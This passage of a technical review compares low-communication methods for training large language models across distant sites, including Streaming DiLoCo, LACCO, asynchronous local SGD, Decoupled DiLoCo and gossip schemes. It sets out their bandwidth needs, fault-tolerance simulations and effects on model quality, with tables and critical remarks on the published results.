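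### How much bandwidth is left to pay for?

Douillard and colleagues simulated a 100-billion-parameter model with 4.9 seconds of computation per step. To reach 95% utilization, synchronous training needed 391 gigabits per second, and plain DiLoCo with a synchronization interval of 100 steps needed 49. Synchronizing the model in fragments lowered this to 11, adding an overlap of one step lowered it to 5.2, and adding 4-bit numbers lowered it to 1.1. Their simulator models each layer separately, so part of each transfer can overlap with work on other layers even when τ is zero. It does not model the speed of the links inside a site.

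The Decoupled DiLoCo Team ran a similar simulation for a 5-billion-parameter model at 8 sites, with one second of computation per step. The middle column below gives their results, and the last column is a simple count of the data each site must send per second to keep up.

| Method | Simulated bandwidth for 95% utilization | Average traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 198 gigabits per second | 140 gigabits per second |
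| 24 fragments, 16 bits | 3.3 gigabits per second | 5.8 gigabits per second |
| 24 fragments, 4 bits | 0.84 gigabits per second | 1.5 gigabits per second |

Synchronous training would need about 2,660 gigabits per second if the chips waited during the whole exchange. The figure of 198 gigabits per second makes sense only if most of the gradient travels while the backward pass is still running. The team states the step time, the number of sites and the ring's traffic factor, but not this assumption.

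The two lower rows are harder to explain because their simulated bandwidths are below the average traffic. Sending one fragment over the two steps of overlap would take 2.9 gigabits per second, close to the simulated 3.3, so the simulator may not account for two fragments always sharing the link. Based on average traffic, fragments reduce the bandwidth needed for synchronous training 24-fold, or 96-fold when also sent in 4 bits. The simulated figures imply 60-fold and 236-fold. Either way, the requirement drops from a large dedicated link to something close to an office connection.

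The same settings work for the running example of a trillion parameters, 8 sites and 10 seconds per step. The interval is now 24 steps, so each site computes for 240 seconds between merges of the same weights.

| Method | Bandwidth per site, each way | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, chips wait | 53 terabits per second | 95% |
| DiLoCo, whole model every 24 steps, chips wait | 2.2 terabits per second | 95% |
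| 24 fragments, chips wait | 2.2 terabits per second | 95% |
| 24 fragments, chips keep computing | 117 gigabits per second | nearly 100% |
| 24 fragments, chips keep computing, 4 bits | 29 gigabits per second | nearly 100% |

Splitting the synchronization into 24 fragments saves no time if the chips stop for each one, because the short waits add up to the same total. The big saving comes from using the whole step for the transfer while the chips keep computing. At 4 bits, a fragment requires 292 gigabits of traffic. An overlap of two steps gives it 20 seconds to arrive, which requires about 15 gigabits per second. But a new fragment leaves every 10 seconds, so two are always in transit and the link has to carry 29 gigabits per second. An interval of 48 steps, with a fragment leaving every other step, would reduce the total to 15.

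The second step of overlap therefore doesn't save bandwidth in this setup, but it leaves room for delays, of which distance causes very little.

In the previous section's example, plain DiLoCo merged every 500 steps and reached 95% utilization on a 100-gigabit link. Streaming DiLoCo can merge about 21 times as often on less than a third of that bandwidth, so the copies have less time to drift apart.

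### Hiding a whole round

An overlap of a few steps is still short compared with the sync interval. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) extended the overlap to an entire round. Learners send their outer gradients at the end of one round and use the average at the end of the next.

Simply applying the average one round late works badly. With two learners, a 500-million-parameter model and an interval of 30 steps, it raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.01. Lowering the outer learning rate reduced the loss to 2.73, but the outer step was still correcting weights that had since changed.

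Eager updates use the fact that each learner has its own latest outer gradient without any communication. The learner averages this gradient with the older ones from all the other learners and applies the result. The loss fell to 2.69, close to the 2.67 without overlap, while the time available for the transfer grew from 0.08 to 2.4 seconds. Extending the overlap to two rounds raised the loss again, to 2.73.

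The method works less well with more learners because a smaller share of the average is fresh, falling from half with two learners to an eighth with eight. Each learner also has a different fresh part and so applies a slightly different update, which means their copies never become identical again.

*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by keeping two versions of the model and alternately training them for H steps each. While the learners train one version, they exchange the outer gradients from the other. When those arrive, every learner applies the same average, so all copies match again. The main version is updated with the mean of its own outer gradient and that of the second version, and no update comes from an earlier round. However, each learner has to store two sets of weights and optimizer data. The idle optimizer data can be kept in the host computer's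 memory.

Kopyshevskiy and colleagues compared the methods on a 134-million-parameter model with an interval of 30 steps. They kept the total batch size fixed, so more learners meant smaller batches for each. The table gives the final loss:

| Learners | DiLoCo, no overlap | LACCO | Eager updates | Simple one-round delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.941 | 2.953 | 2.946 | 3.027 |
| 4 | 2.961 | 2.988 | 3.020 | 3.117 |
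| 8 | 3.029 | 3.054 | 3.183 | 3.209 |
| 16 | 3.143 | 3.154 | 3.445 | 3.353 |

Eager updates work fine with two learners, the only case Kale and colleagues tested, but fall behind quickly as more are added. At 16 learners they do worse than the simple delay they were meant to fix. LACCO stays within 1% of DiLoCo throughout, although the gap widens when the interval exceeds about 30 steps. On real hardware, with 500 million parameters and four learners, LACCO ran 1.9 times as fast as DiLoCo over links of 0.5 gigabits per second, but only 1.07 times as fast at 5 gigabits per second, because there was little waiting left to hide.

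These models are tiny, and the main comparison doesn't include Streaming DiLoCo. A comparison with it would matter most for the running example, where fragments already fill the link. Sending the whole model at 4 bits over a 240-second round takes the same 29 gigabits per second as sending one fragment per step, but the result is 240 seconds old when the learners use it, compared with 20 seconds for a fragment.

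Spreading communication over a whole round of computation is more useful when the synchronization interval H is long. If H is 500 and there are still 24 fragments, one is sent about every 21 steps. With a two-step overlap, the link needs 15 gigabits per second but is idle about 90% of the time. Spreading the same traffic over the whole round reduces the required bandwidth to 1.4 gigabits per second.

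### Compressing every step instead

Another family of methods still exchanges data at every step, but much less of it. *DeMo* (2024), short for Decoupled Momentum, uses momentum, the running average of past gradients that many optimizers keep. Averaging the momentum of all machines gives the same result as averaging their gradients first, so each machine can keep its own momentum and share that instead of its gradients.

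The momentum is as large as the gradient, so sharing all of it wouldn't reduce communication. DeMo applies a transform similar to the one in JPEG image compression, which packs most of the information into a few numbers, and sends only the largest. Each machine then subtracts what it sent from its local momentum. The rest stays there and can be sent at later steps, which is a form of error feedback. DeToNATION, a later framework, uses this compression only between groups of chips and averages gradients in full within each group, so that the model doesn't have to fit on a single chip.

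The machines in DeMo all apply the same update at every step, so their copies of the model stay identical and there is no outer step to tune. However, all of the communication savings must come from compression. With the 0.28 bits per parameter assumed above, each site in the running example would exchange 1,960 gigabits every 10 seconds, which would need about 196 gigabits per second. Sending the same amount once every 24 steps would average about 8 gigabits per second. DeMo also gives the sites only one step to deliver each message, so a site that falls behind immediately delays the others. Streaming DiLoCo, eager updates and LACCO allow more time, but they also eventually have to wait for the slowest learner.

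## What happens when sites run at different speeds or drop out?

Every method described so far has to wait for its slowest learner at some point. If one of the 8 sites in the running example has older chips and needs 12 seconds per step while the others need 10, the seven faster sites idle for 2 of every 12 seconds, which wastes about 15% of the run's chip time. If that site loses power, the other seven stop until it comes back or until engineers restart the job without it.

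In *HALoS*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated a harsher case, with 16 learners in four regions whose speeds differed by up to a factor of ten. Under DiLoCo with 32 steps between merges, the learners were stalled 47.5% of the time. The obvious remedy is to let each learner merge its results whenever it finishes.

### Merging one learner at a time

In asynchronous local SGD, a server holds the shared weights. Each learner takes its inner steps and sends its outer gradient, the server applies it immediately, and the learner starts its next round from the new weights. While a slow learner works through its round, the server keeps merging results from the others, so the slow learner's outer gradient is based on weights the server has since replaced. Staleness is the number of merges since the learner received those weights.

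In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of unequal speeds with five learners that took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds per step. The fastest learner supplied 58% of all merges, and its updates were less than one merge old on average. The two slowest together supplied 12%, and their updates were 14 and 17 merges old.

The first tests on language models suggested that something other than staleness was the main problem. Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, trained a 20-million-parameter model with four learners. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 41.35, and its asynchronous version reached about 44.3, which is worse. The asynchronous version did equally badly however much the learners' speeds differed, even when they all ran at the same speed.

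The outer momentum explains much of this. Suppose four equally fast learners return the same outer gradient g. DiLoCo averages them and takes one outer step. The asynchronous server takes four steps in a row, and each one adds to the momentum that drives the next. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and the same outer learning rate, the algebra of Liu and colleagues gives these movements, where b is the momentum from before:

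| | From the new outer gradient | From the old momentum |
|---|---|---|
| One merged step | 1.9 g | 0.8 b |
| Four steps in a row | 12.1 g | 2.8 b |

The first part grows 6.4-fold and the second 3.4-fold. A lower learning rate shrinks both by the same factor, so it can't restore the balance.

Neither giving old updates less weight nor discarding those more than 10 merges old helped much. Two other changes worked. The first, delayed Nesterov, applies each outer gradient on arrival without momentum, and updates the momentum only once every few merges, using the average of those gradients. The second gives slow learners fewer inner steps, so that a learner at half speed takes 25 steps while the fastest takes 50 and both finish at about the same time. With both changes, perplexity was between 41.1 and 41.3 at every speed difference tested, about the same as DiLoCo's. At 150 million parameters,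 the largest size tested, the two methods were also about equal, at 17.26 and 17.23.

The second change restores much of the synchrony that the asynchronous version gave up. Kim and colleagues show how far it goes on its own. They simulated the time each method needs to bring a 410-million-parameter model to the same validation loss:

| Method | Time, relative to HALoS | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
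| DiLoCo | 7.5 | 12.3 billion |
| DiLoCo, fewer steps for slow learners | 3.9 | 10.8 billion |
| Asynchronous local SGD | 2.1 | 16.1 billion |
| HALoS | 1.0 | 11.8 billion |

Adjusting the step counts nearly halved DiLoCo's time without any asynchrony. Asynchronous local SGD was faster still but less statistically efficient, using 31% more tokens than plain DiLoCo. Its learners also spent 29% of their time waiting to exchange data with a server that was usually in another region.

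HALoS removes that wait by giving each region its own server. Learners exchange results with the regional server over fast local links. After 32 merges, the regional server sends the accumulated change to a global server and keeps merging local results while it waits for the reply. When the new global model arrives, the regional server mixes it into its own model with a weight of 25%, which keeps most of the work done in the meantime.

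The 7.5-fold speedup depends on the tenfold spread in chip speeds, and neither baseline overlaps communication with computation as Streaming DiLoCo does. HALoS can also be fragile. Training diverged when the regions had 2, 4, 4 and 6 learners with one server each, and recovered only after the team assigned one server to every two learners.

Different data at each site makes all of this harder, because the fastest learner pulls the model toward its own texts. Liu and colleagues avoid this by assigning each free learner the part of the data that is furthest behind, but every site must be able to read all the data. Al Asif and colleagues instead compare each tensor of an arriving outer gradient with the outer momentum. They keep the tensors that agree with it and, in the others, weaken only the part that points the opposite way. When learners ran at different speeds and each trained on a different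 language, the final loss was 7.91, compared with 7.96 for a method that corrects the whole update at once. A loss of 7.91 is a perplexity of about 2,700, so these models had barely begun to learn, and the result is weak evidence about serious training runs.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google published Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026. It keeps the fragments and the two-step overlap of Streaming DiLoCo but replaces the all-reduce between learners with a synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary CPUs and holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes the cycle as follows:

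1. Each learner trains without pausing. After every step, it copies its weights to the memory of its host computers and reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum K, have reported. In most of the experiments, K was 1.
3. The synchronizer then waits a little longer, for a grace window, so that slightly slower learners can join.
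4. It fetches the fragment from the learners that reported, weights their contributions, merges them, and takes the outer step. An absent learner gets a weight of zero.
5. It sends the new fragment to all connected learners, which overwrite their local copies when it arrives.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise be wasted. With an overlap of two steps, a fragment in the running example has 20 seconds to make its round trip. If the first learner reports after 1 second and the exchange takes 3 seconds (about right for a 4-bit fragment on a 100-gigabit link), the synchronizer can use part of the remaining 16 seconds to wait for more learners without delaying anyone. The team capped the window at one step, or 10 seconds here.

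A learner's weight in the merge is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. A half-speed learner that has taken 12 full steps therefore counts half as much as a healthy learner that has taken 24. A learner that has lost half its chips and taken 24 steps on half-size batches has processed as many tokens as the half-speed learner, but it counts only a quarter as much as the healthy one because its steps are smaller.

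The weights therefore reflect how much work a learner did but not how old its starting point was. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) criticizes the whole DiLoCo family for this omission. Decoupled DiLoCo limits the harm from old starting points in other ways, since a learner that resumes after a short pause first applies all the fragments it missed.

### Merging length and direction separately

An outer learning rate tuned for one number of learners is also wrong for another. The outer gradients of different learners are almost perpendicular, so the length of their average shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of learners, as in the 2023 DiLoCo tests. The average is about 35% as long as a single learner's gradient with 8 learners, and 50% as long with 4.

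The Decoupled DiLoCo Team solves this with radial-directional averaging, which averages the lengths and directions separately and then multiplies the results. For example, the outer gradients (4, 0) and (0, 2) have an average length of 3 and a diagonal average direction, so they merge into (2.12, 2.12). Plain averaging gives (2, 1), whose length is only 2.24. Radial-directional averaging also gives both learners equal weight in the direction, whereas plain averaging favors the one that moved farther.

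With 8 learners, the choice of merging method made no consistent difference to a 2-billion-parameter model. With 16, the new method raised the average score on vision tests from 28.2 to 33.6 and on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5. The method does not suit the token embedding table, whose outer gradients are often not close to perpendicular, so the team merges that table by plain averaging.

### Bringing a learner back

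A learner that has been disconnected too long, or that joins for the first time, needs a recent copy of the whole model. It connects to the synchronizer, records the time stamp on the first fragment it receives, and requests the weights and optimizer data from a healthy learner. The healthy learner sends them once it has received the same time stamp. During the transfer, the new learner stores every fragment the synchronizer sends, then applies them in sequence to catch up. The other learners keep training throughout, as long as the copy arrives within H steps.

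For a very large model, this transfer needs much more bandwidth than the regular merges. The weights and optimizer data in the running example total 12 terabytes, or 96,000 gigabits. Sending them within 24 steps of 10 seconds requires 400 gigabits per second, nearly 14 times the 29 gigabits per second that the 4-bit fragments need. On a link sized only for the fragments, the copy would take almost an hour, and the rest of the system would have to wait once the 24-step limit had passed. A company that expects sites to come and go, as it would when borrowing idle serving chips, has to size its links for returning sites as well as for merges. The 5-billion-parameter models in most of Google's failure tests are 200 times smaller, so the transfer has little effect there.

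### Goodput when chips fail

In the team's simulation, where each chip fails about once a year, a failed chip takes its slice (a group of tightly linked chips) out of the run until it returns. The cluster then needs some tens of seconds to reconfigure. The resulting goodput depends on the number of chips:

| Setup | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
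| Synchronous, stops at every failure | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, continues on the remaining chips | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 88% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

The gain comes almost entirely from making each failure affect fewer chips. Eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total reach the same 88% as one synchronous job with 150,000 chips, because each learner has 150,000 chips and pauses without stopping the others.

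Google's blog post, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), has a chart with 27% for standard data parallelism and 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo. The 27% belongs to a synchronous job that cannot continue on the remaining chips. Google's own Gemini models already train with a system that can, so 58% is the fairer comparison. Decoupling then multiplies useful work by 1.5, where the chart suggests 3.3. (The chart is labeled as simulated, but the 58% is missing from it.)

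Google's simulation also assumes a high failure rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes at that scale at Meta, or about one every 3.4 years per GPU. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 350,000 do in the simulation. The table then suggests roughly 80% for the flexible synchronous job and 96% for 8 learners, a much smaller gap.

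Google's assumption about recovery time has the opposite effect. Meta needed up to 10 minutes to restart a synchronous job on about 98,000 GPUs, including about 200 seconds to reconnect the GPUs. Losing 10 of every 18 minutes left only 44% of the time for training.

Salpekar and colleagues fixed much of this while keeping training synchronous. They split the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each group in a single building with its own copy of the model. When one copy failed, the others kept exchanging gradients while it restarted. A returning copy loads recent weights from other GPUs and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed, which puts it back in sync. The pause per failure fell from 10 minutes to 3, and the share of time spent training rose to 80%. That share includes all time in which the job makes progress, even with one copy missing, so it is not directly comparable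 to Google's goodput.

Fault tolerance alone is therefore a weak reason to adopt Decoupled DiLoCo within a single campus. But Meta's approach exchanges full gradients at every step, so it needs fast links that scattered sites lack. For those sites, the choice is between Decoupled DiLoCo and other low-communication methods, all of which need a way to handle missing learners.

Google's simulation also leaves out the failures most typical of scattered sites. Its parameters describe chips, their speeds and their recovery, but a power cut or a broken fiber would remove a whole site. With 8 equal sites, that is an eighth of the capacity, however well the software works. The synchronizer can also fail, so the team runs it on CPUs, which are more reliable, and keeps regular checkpoints as a fallback.

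### Mixing chip generations

To test uneven speeds, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners, four on each of two types of Google TPU. (The paper's text calls them v5e and v5p, but its results table and the blog post list v6e and v5p.) The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of random variation in speed.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Average on text tests | Average on vision tests |
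|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 learners | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 learner | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 learner | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The middle row again shows the weakness of asynchronous local SGD. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the synchronizer usually merged a single learner at a time, and the model got much worse even though no chip ever waited. Waiting at most one step restored the scores to the level of the fully synchronized run without reducing goodput.

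The window can handle an 18% difference because the learners finish their steps fairly close together. A learner three times slower than the rest would miss most merges and have little weight in those it joined, but its chips would still count as busy in the goodput figure. Uneven sites can reduce the problem by adjusting their batch sizes or chip counts. The team partly did this, using a different number of devices for each of the two chip types because their memory differs.

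### Training across the United States

In the most realistic test of distance, eight learners trained a 12-billion-parameter model, with three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the links between these regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Steps took about as long as they did with all eight learners in one data center, because each exchange fit within a single computing step.

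Douillard also reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. A gap of this kind is expected, because averaging full gradients at 16 bits would require each of the eight learners to send 336 gigabits per step, which takes 67 to 168 seconds on these links. A fragment one twenty-fourth that size takes 3 to 7 seconds to send, and the chips keep computing during the transfer.

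The ratio reflects the links more than the two methods. The synchronous job ran over whatever bandwidth was available, which nobody planning a large synchronous run would do. On a reserved link of 300 gigabits per second, the full exchange would take about one second. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team calls its comparison "somewhat contrived" for this reason, a caveat missing from the blog post. More usefully, the run shows that distance and a modest connection did not slow Decoupled DiLoCo down. The team reports speed but no test scores for this run, so the evidence on model quality comes from its other experiments.

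### Doing without a synchronizer

Gossip methods don't require all learners to have the same weights after a merge. In Gensyn's NoLoCo, each learner averages with a new randomly chosen partner at each merge. Information from one learner takes several rounds to reach the others, but a slow learner delays only its current partner.

The model copies never become identical, so the outer step needs a correction. *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the momentum that pulls each learner's shared weights toward the average of the pair. It also routes the intermediate results of pipeline parallelism randomly, so a layer in one copy regularly works with layers from other copies. Even without any merging, this routing reduced the spread of the weights by 10 to 15%.

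On 32 GPUs with links of 0.1 gigabits per second, NoLoCo took 15 seconds per inner step and DiLoCo took 62. At 100 gigabits per second, they took practically the same time. NoLoCo's final models were slightly better in most tests. The largest model, with 6.8 billion parameters and 16 copies, reached a perplexity of 16.6 on web text with NoLoCo, against 17.3 with DiLoCo and 15.7 with synchronous training.

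The fourfold speedup would not carry over to the running example. Kolehmainen and colleagues derive NoLoCo's advantage from a comparison with a tree-shaped all-reduce, which takes longer as learners are added. In a ring, each site sends at most twice the size of the model, however many sites there are. A NoLoCo learner also sends twice the size of the model, because it sends its partner both its outer gradient and its previous shared weights. With 8 sites, that is 32,000 gigabits per merge, slightly more than the ring's 28,000. The learner can send half of this while its chips compute, but NoLoCo's main benefit here is that no site waits for all the others.

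*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, from Pluralis Research, separates averaging the weights from averaging the outer gradients. Each learner applies the outer step to its own copy and immediately starts the next round, while all learners average their weights in the background. At the end of the round, each learner applies its latest outer gradient to the averaged weights. No update is old, but the learners start each round from slightly different weights. An optional second exchange, in which pairs of learners average their outer gradients while the chips wait, brings the copies closer together.

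The Pluralis team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs with a sync interval of 100 steps, and simulated the utilization for links of 0.2 gigabits per second:

| Method | Perplexity | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 14.85 | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 53% |
| Random pairs for both exchanges, similar to NoLoCo | 15.83 | 66% |
| Background average only | 15.91 | 100% |
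| Background average, then random pairs | 15.60 | 66% |

In this test the paired, NoLoCo-like version did worse than DiLoCo, the opposite of Gensyn's result. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the paired version lacks NoLoCo's random routes and part of its correction, and the two teams used different momentum settings for DiLoCo. The gap grew with more learners. With 16 learners and a third of the tokens, the paired version reached 22.2, compared with 20.0 for DiLoCo.

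Gossip handles broken connections well. An all-reduce has to start over if one link fails partway through, but a failed exchange between two partners only makes the copies mix a little less in that round. In a simulation where 5% of exchanges failed, DiLoCo's utilization dropped at every bandwidth, and the paired version was unaffected. These tests don't show how gossip handles missing learners or unequal speeds, because all eight learners took the same number of steps per round. The Pluralis team lists full fault tolerance as future work.

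All the methods above require each learner to hold a full copy of the model. *AsyncMesh*, by Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), instead lets a single copy span slow links by running the stages of a pipeline on slightly outdated weights and correcting for the delay. It matched synchronous training on models of up to 1 billion parameters. If it also works on larger models, it could make use of groups of chips too small to be learners on their own.

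A synchronizer is more practical for a company with eight sites of its own. The company can afford a few reliable CPU machines, the ring requires no more communication than gossip, and the synchronizer can weight each site by the work it has done. Gossip is more useful when hundreds of participants connect over links that nobody controls.

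## How much model quality is lost, and does the loss grow?

With the methods described so far, eight learners that merge only occasionally spend less time waiting but usually learn a little less from the same tokens than one synchronous job does. Controlled comparisons stop at 15 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether this deficit shrinks or grows at the running example's scale of a trillion parameters.

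### The gap across model sizes

The most systematic measurements come from Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained models of seven sizes, both synchronously and with 1, 2, 4 and 8 learners that merged every 30 steps. Every model got 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most compute-efficient ratio. For each combination, the team searched over batch sizes and learning rates and kept the run with the lowest loss, so the synchronous baseline is stronger than the one in the 2023 DiLoCo experiments.

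The table shows the loss relative to synchronous training, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse:

| Parameters | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
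| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

More learners nearly always meant a higher loss, and larger models lost less. But the improvement with size may already have stopped. With four learners, the gap was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. (The paper prints 0.18% for the middle one, but its losses of 2.230 and 2.224 differ by 0.27%.)

The two largest models are weaker evidence, because the team predicted their settings from the smaller models instead of searching for them. For single-learner DiLoCo at 10 billion parameters, two ways of predicting the settings gave losses of 2.103 and 2.086. Synchronous training reached 2.090, so whether DiLoCo did better or worse depended on the prediction method. It is hard to say more about gaps of 0.2% or 0.3% at this size than that they are small.

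Charles and colleagues also fitted curves to the results up to 2.4 billion parameters. With N parameters, the fitted loss is 18.129 × N^−0.0953 for synchronous training and 21.051 × N^−0.1018 for eight learners. The second curve falls faster, and the two cross at about 10 billion parameters. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the curves give a loss 3% lower for eight learners than for synchronous training.

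That forecast isn't safe to rely on. The same kind of fit predicts that four learners catch up at about 4 billion parameters, but the actual run at that size was still behind. These curves also fall toward a loss of zero, which no model can reach because text is never fully predictable. The team's other formula, fitted to the same data, covers all learner counts at once and gives the loss as 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116 for N parameters and M learners. Under this formula, each doubling of the learners raises the loss by 0.8% at every model size, so the gap never shrinks.

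In an independent study, *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the trend only in part. They tuned models of 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters with up to 16 learners. With 16 learners, the gap to synchronous training shrank steadily as models grew, but this did not hold at every learner count. They suspect that differences in data, tuning or the learning-rate schedule explain the discrepancy, but do not know which.

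### Larger batches and longer intervals

The comparison also depends on the batch size. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, the best total batch for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is about 3.5 times as large for DiLoCo with eight learners as for synchronous training. A larger batch means fewer steps for the same number of tokens, so a company with enough chips finishes sooner. As the batch grew, synchronous AdamW got worse quickly and DiLoCo overtook it, first with two and four learners and eventually with eight. A company that uses large batches to finish sooner would therefore see a smaller gap than the table suggests, or none.

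Much of this tolerance comes from the outer step, though. Single-learner DiLoCo lost very little quality when the batch doubled or quadrupled, and a tightly coupled cluster can use it too.

The evidence conflicts on whether long sync intervals do more harm to larger models. Charles and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 300 steps and retuned the outer learning rate for each. Merging at every step was worst. Among the other intervals, longer ones raised the loss, but less so for larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports the opposite trend. An interval of 1,000 steps had little effect at 160 million parameters but did noticeable harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion. Both could be right, since the ranges differ. The 24-step interval in the running example is well inside the range that Charles and colleagues tested, but the original DiLoCo's 500-step interval is outside it.

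### Google's tests in 2026

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares benchmark scores instead of losses. The models are variants of Google's Gemma 4, trained on text and images. Each score below is the average of seven tests. All the low-communication runs used eight learners and had no simulated failures.

| Model | Training tokens | Text, synchronous | Text, 8 learners | Vision, synchronous | Vision, 8 learners |
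|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 260 billion | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

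The team describes the two methods as matching at every scale, which is fair for text. The eight learners' small leads at 5 billion (72 billion tokens) and 9 billion parameters come from one reading test, BoolQ, where they scored more than 3 points higher. Without BoolQ, synchronous training leads by about 0.2 points at both sizes.

The vision results are less convincing. The 5-billion-parameter model trained on 72 billion tokens scored lower on all seven vision tests, and the 9-billion-parameter model scored lower on six. Some of this may be noise. Three synchronous runs of the 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which differed only in their simulated hardware failures, averaged 58.7, 58.5 and 59.4 on vision, and their scores on one test ranged from 32.4 to 36.2. A 0.9-point difference is therefore unremarkable, but the 2.1-point drop at 5 billion parameters looks more like a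 real loss.

More tokens seem to help. At 2 billion parameters, the eight learners trail slightly on 26 billion tokens and lead on 1.3 trillion. But 1.3 trillion tokens is 650 per parameter, and this kind of overtraining also made DiLoCo look better in 2023. When Charles and colleagues trained models on 4 and 16 times the usual number of tokens, the relative gaps stayed about the same.

The mixture-of-experts result is more surprising, because these models need a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the sub-networks, and each learner can balance only its own tokens. The scores were still within a point of synchronous training.

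Adding learners can lower model quality. With 2, 4, 8 and 16 learners, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 55.1, 55.9, 54.4 and 54.5 on text, and 36.8, 36.8, 37.6 and 33.6 on vision. The drop from 8 to 16 learners recurred in both sets of runs with simulated failures, where it was 1.5 and 3.0 points. The team expects larger models and more tokens to reduce the drop.

### Does the damage show up later?

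A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on instructions, dialogue and worked problems. A model could match on pretraining scores and still respond badly to this stage, so the Google team put three of its 5-billion-parameter models through the same post-training:

| Pretraining | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GMMLU (many languages) | GSM8K (math) | HumanEval (code) |
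|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| 8 learners | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| 8 learners, simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the difference between 22.0 and 22.6 is one problem. The higher math score is not good evidence for DiLoCo either, because the two DiLoCo models differ from each other by 6.7 points, and whatever caused that could also have caused much of their lead over the synchronous model. The drop on MMLU-Pro is harder to dismiss. That test has about 12,000 questions, too many for a 3-point difference to come from the choice of questions, and both DiLoCo models scored lower. But the comparison includes only one synchronous model, which may have scored well by chance. Several runs of each kind would settle this and would take little of Google's compute.

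*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result for a small open-source model. The team used nanochat, a compact program that covers everything from pretraining to a working chatbot, and trained its 550-million-parameter model with eight learners that synchronized every 100 steps. The model scored 0.179 on CORE, a combined test of pretrained models, compared with 0.207 for synchronous training. After fine-tuning on dialogue, it scored 0.016 on a similar test for chat models, compared with 0.119. Switching to synchronous training for the later stages did not help.

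Acker and colleagues attribute the collapse to "irreversible representation drift", meaning that the learners' internal representations diverged and averaging left them incoherent. They offer this as a hypothesis, and they measured losses and test scores, not the representations themselves. The Google team replied that this version of DiLoCo was already worse in pretraining and that post-training does not close such gaps.

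The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the DiLoCo model scored about 24% to 25% on three multiple-choice tests after fine-tuning, which is what guessing among four answers would produce. A somewhat worse pretrained model shouldn't score that low.

The pretraining gap also looks suspiciously large. Acker and colleagues report a loss difference of 0.15 to 0.20 and regard it as in line with Google's scaling study, but in that study Charles and colleagues measured only 0.045 at the same model size and learner count. The nanochat team took its settings from the Google study, which had tuned them for AdamW, but nanochat's learners use Muon. Poor settings or an error in the code seem more likely than a general flaw in DiLoCo. The experiment shows that a model can have a serious problem despite a smooth pretraining curve, so anyone adopting these methods should also test the model after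 fine-tuning.

### Why more learners are harder to merge

When more learners are merged, more of their nearly perpendicular outer gradients cancels out. If the total batch size is fixed, each learner also gets a smaller share of it, which makes its gradients noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) proves, for a simplified DiLoCo that uses plain SGD throughout, that several learners produce more noise than one learner with the same total batch size and learning rates.

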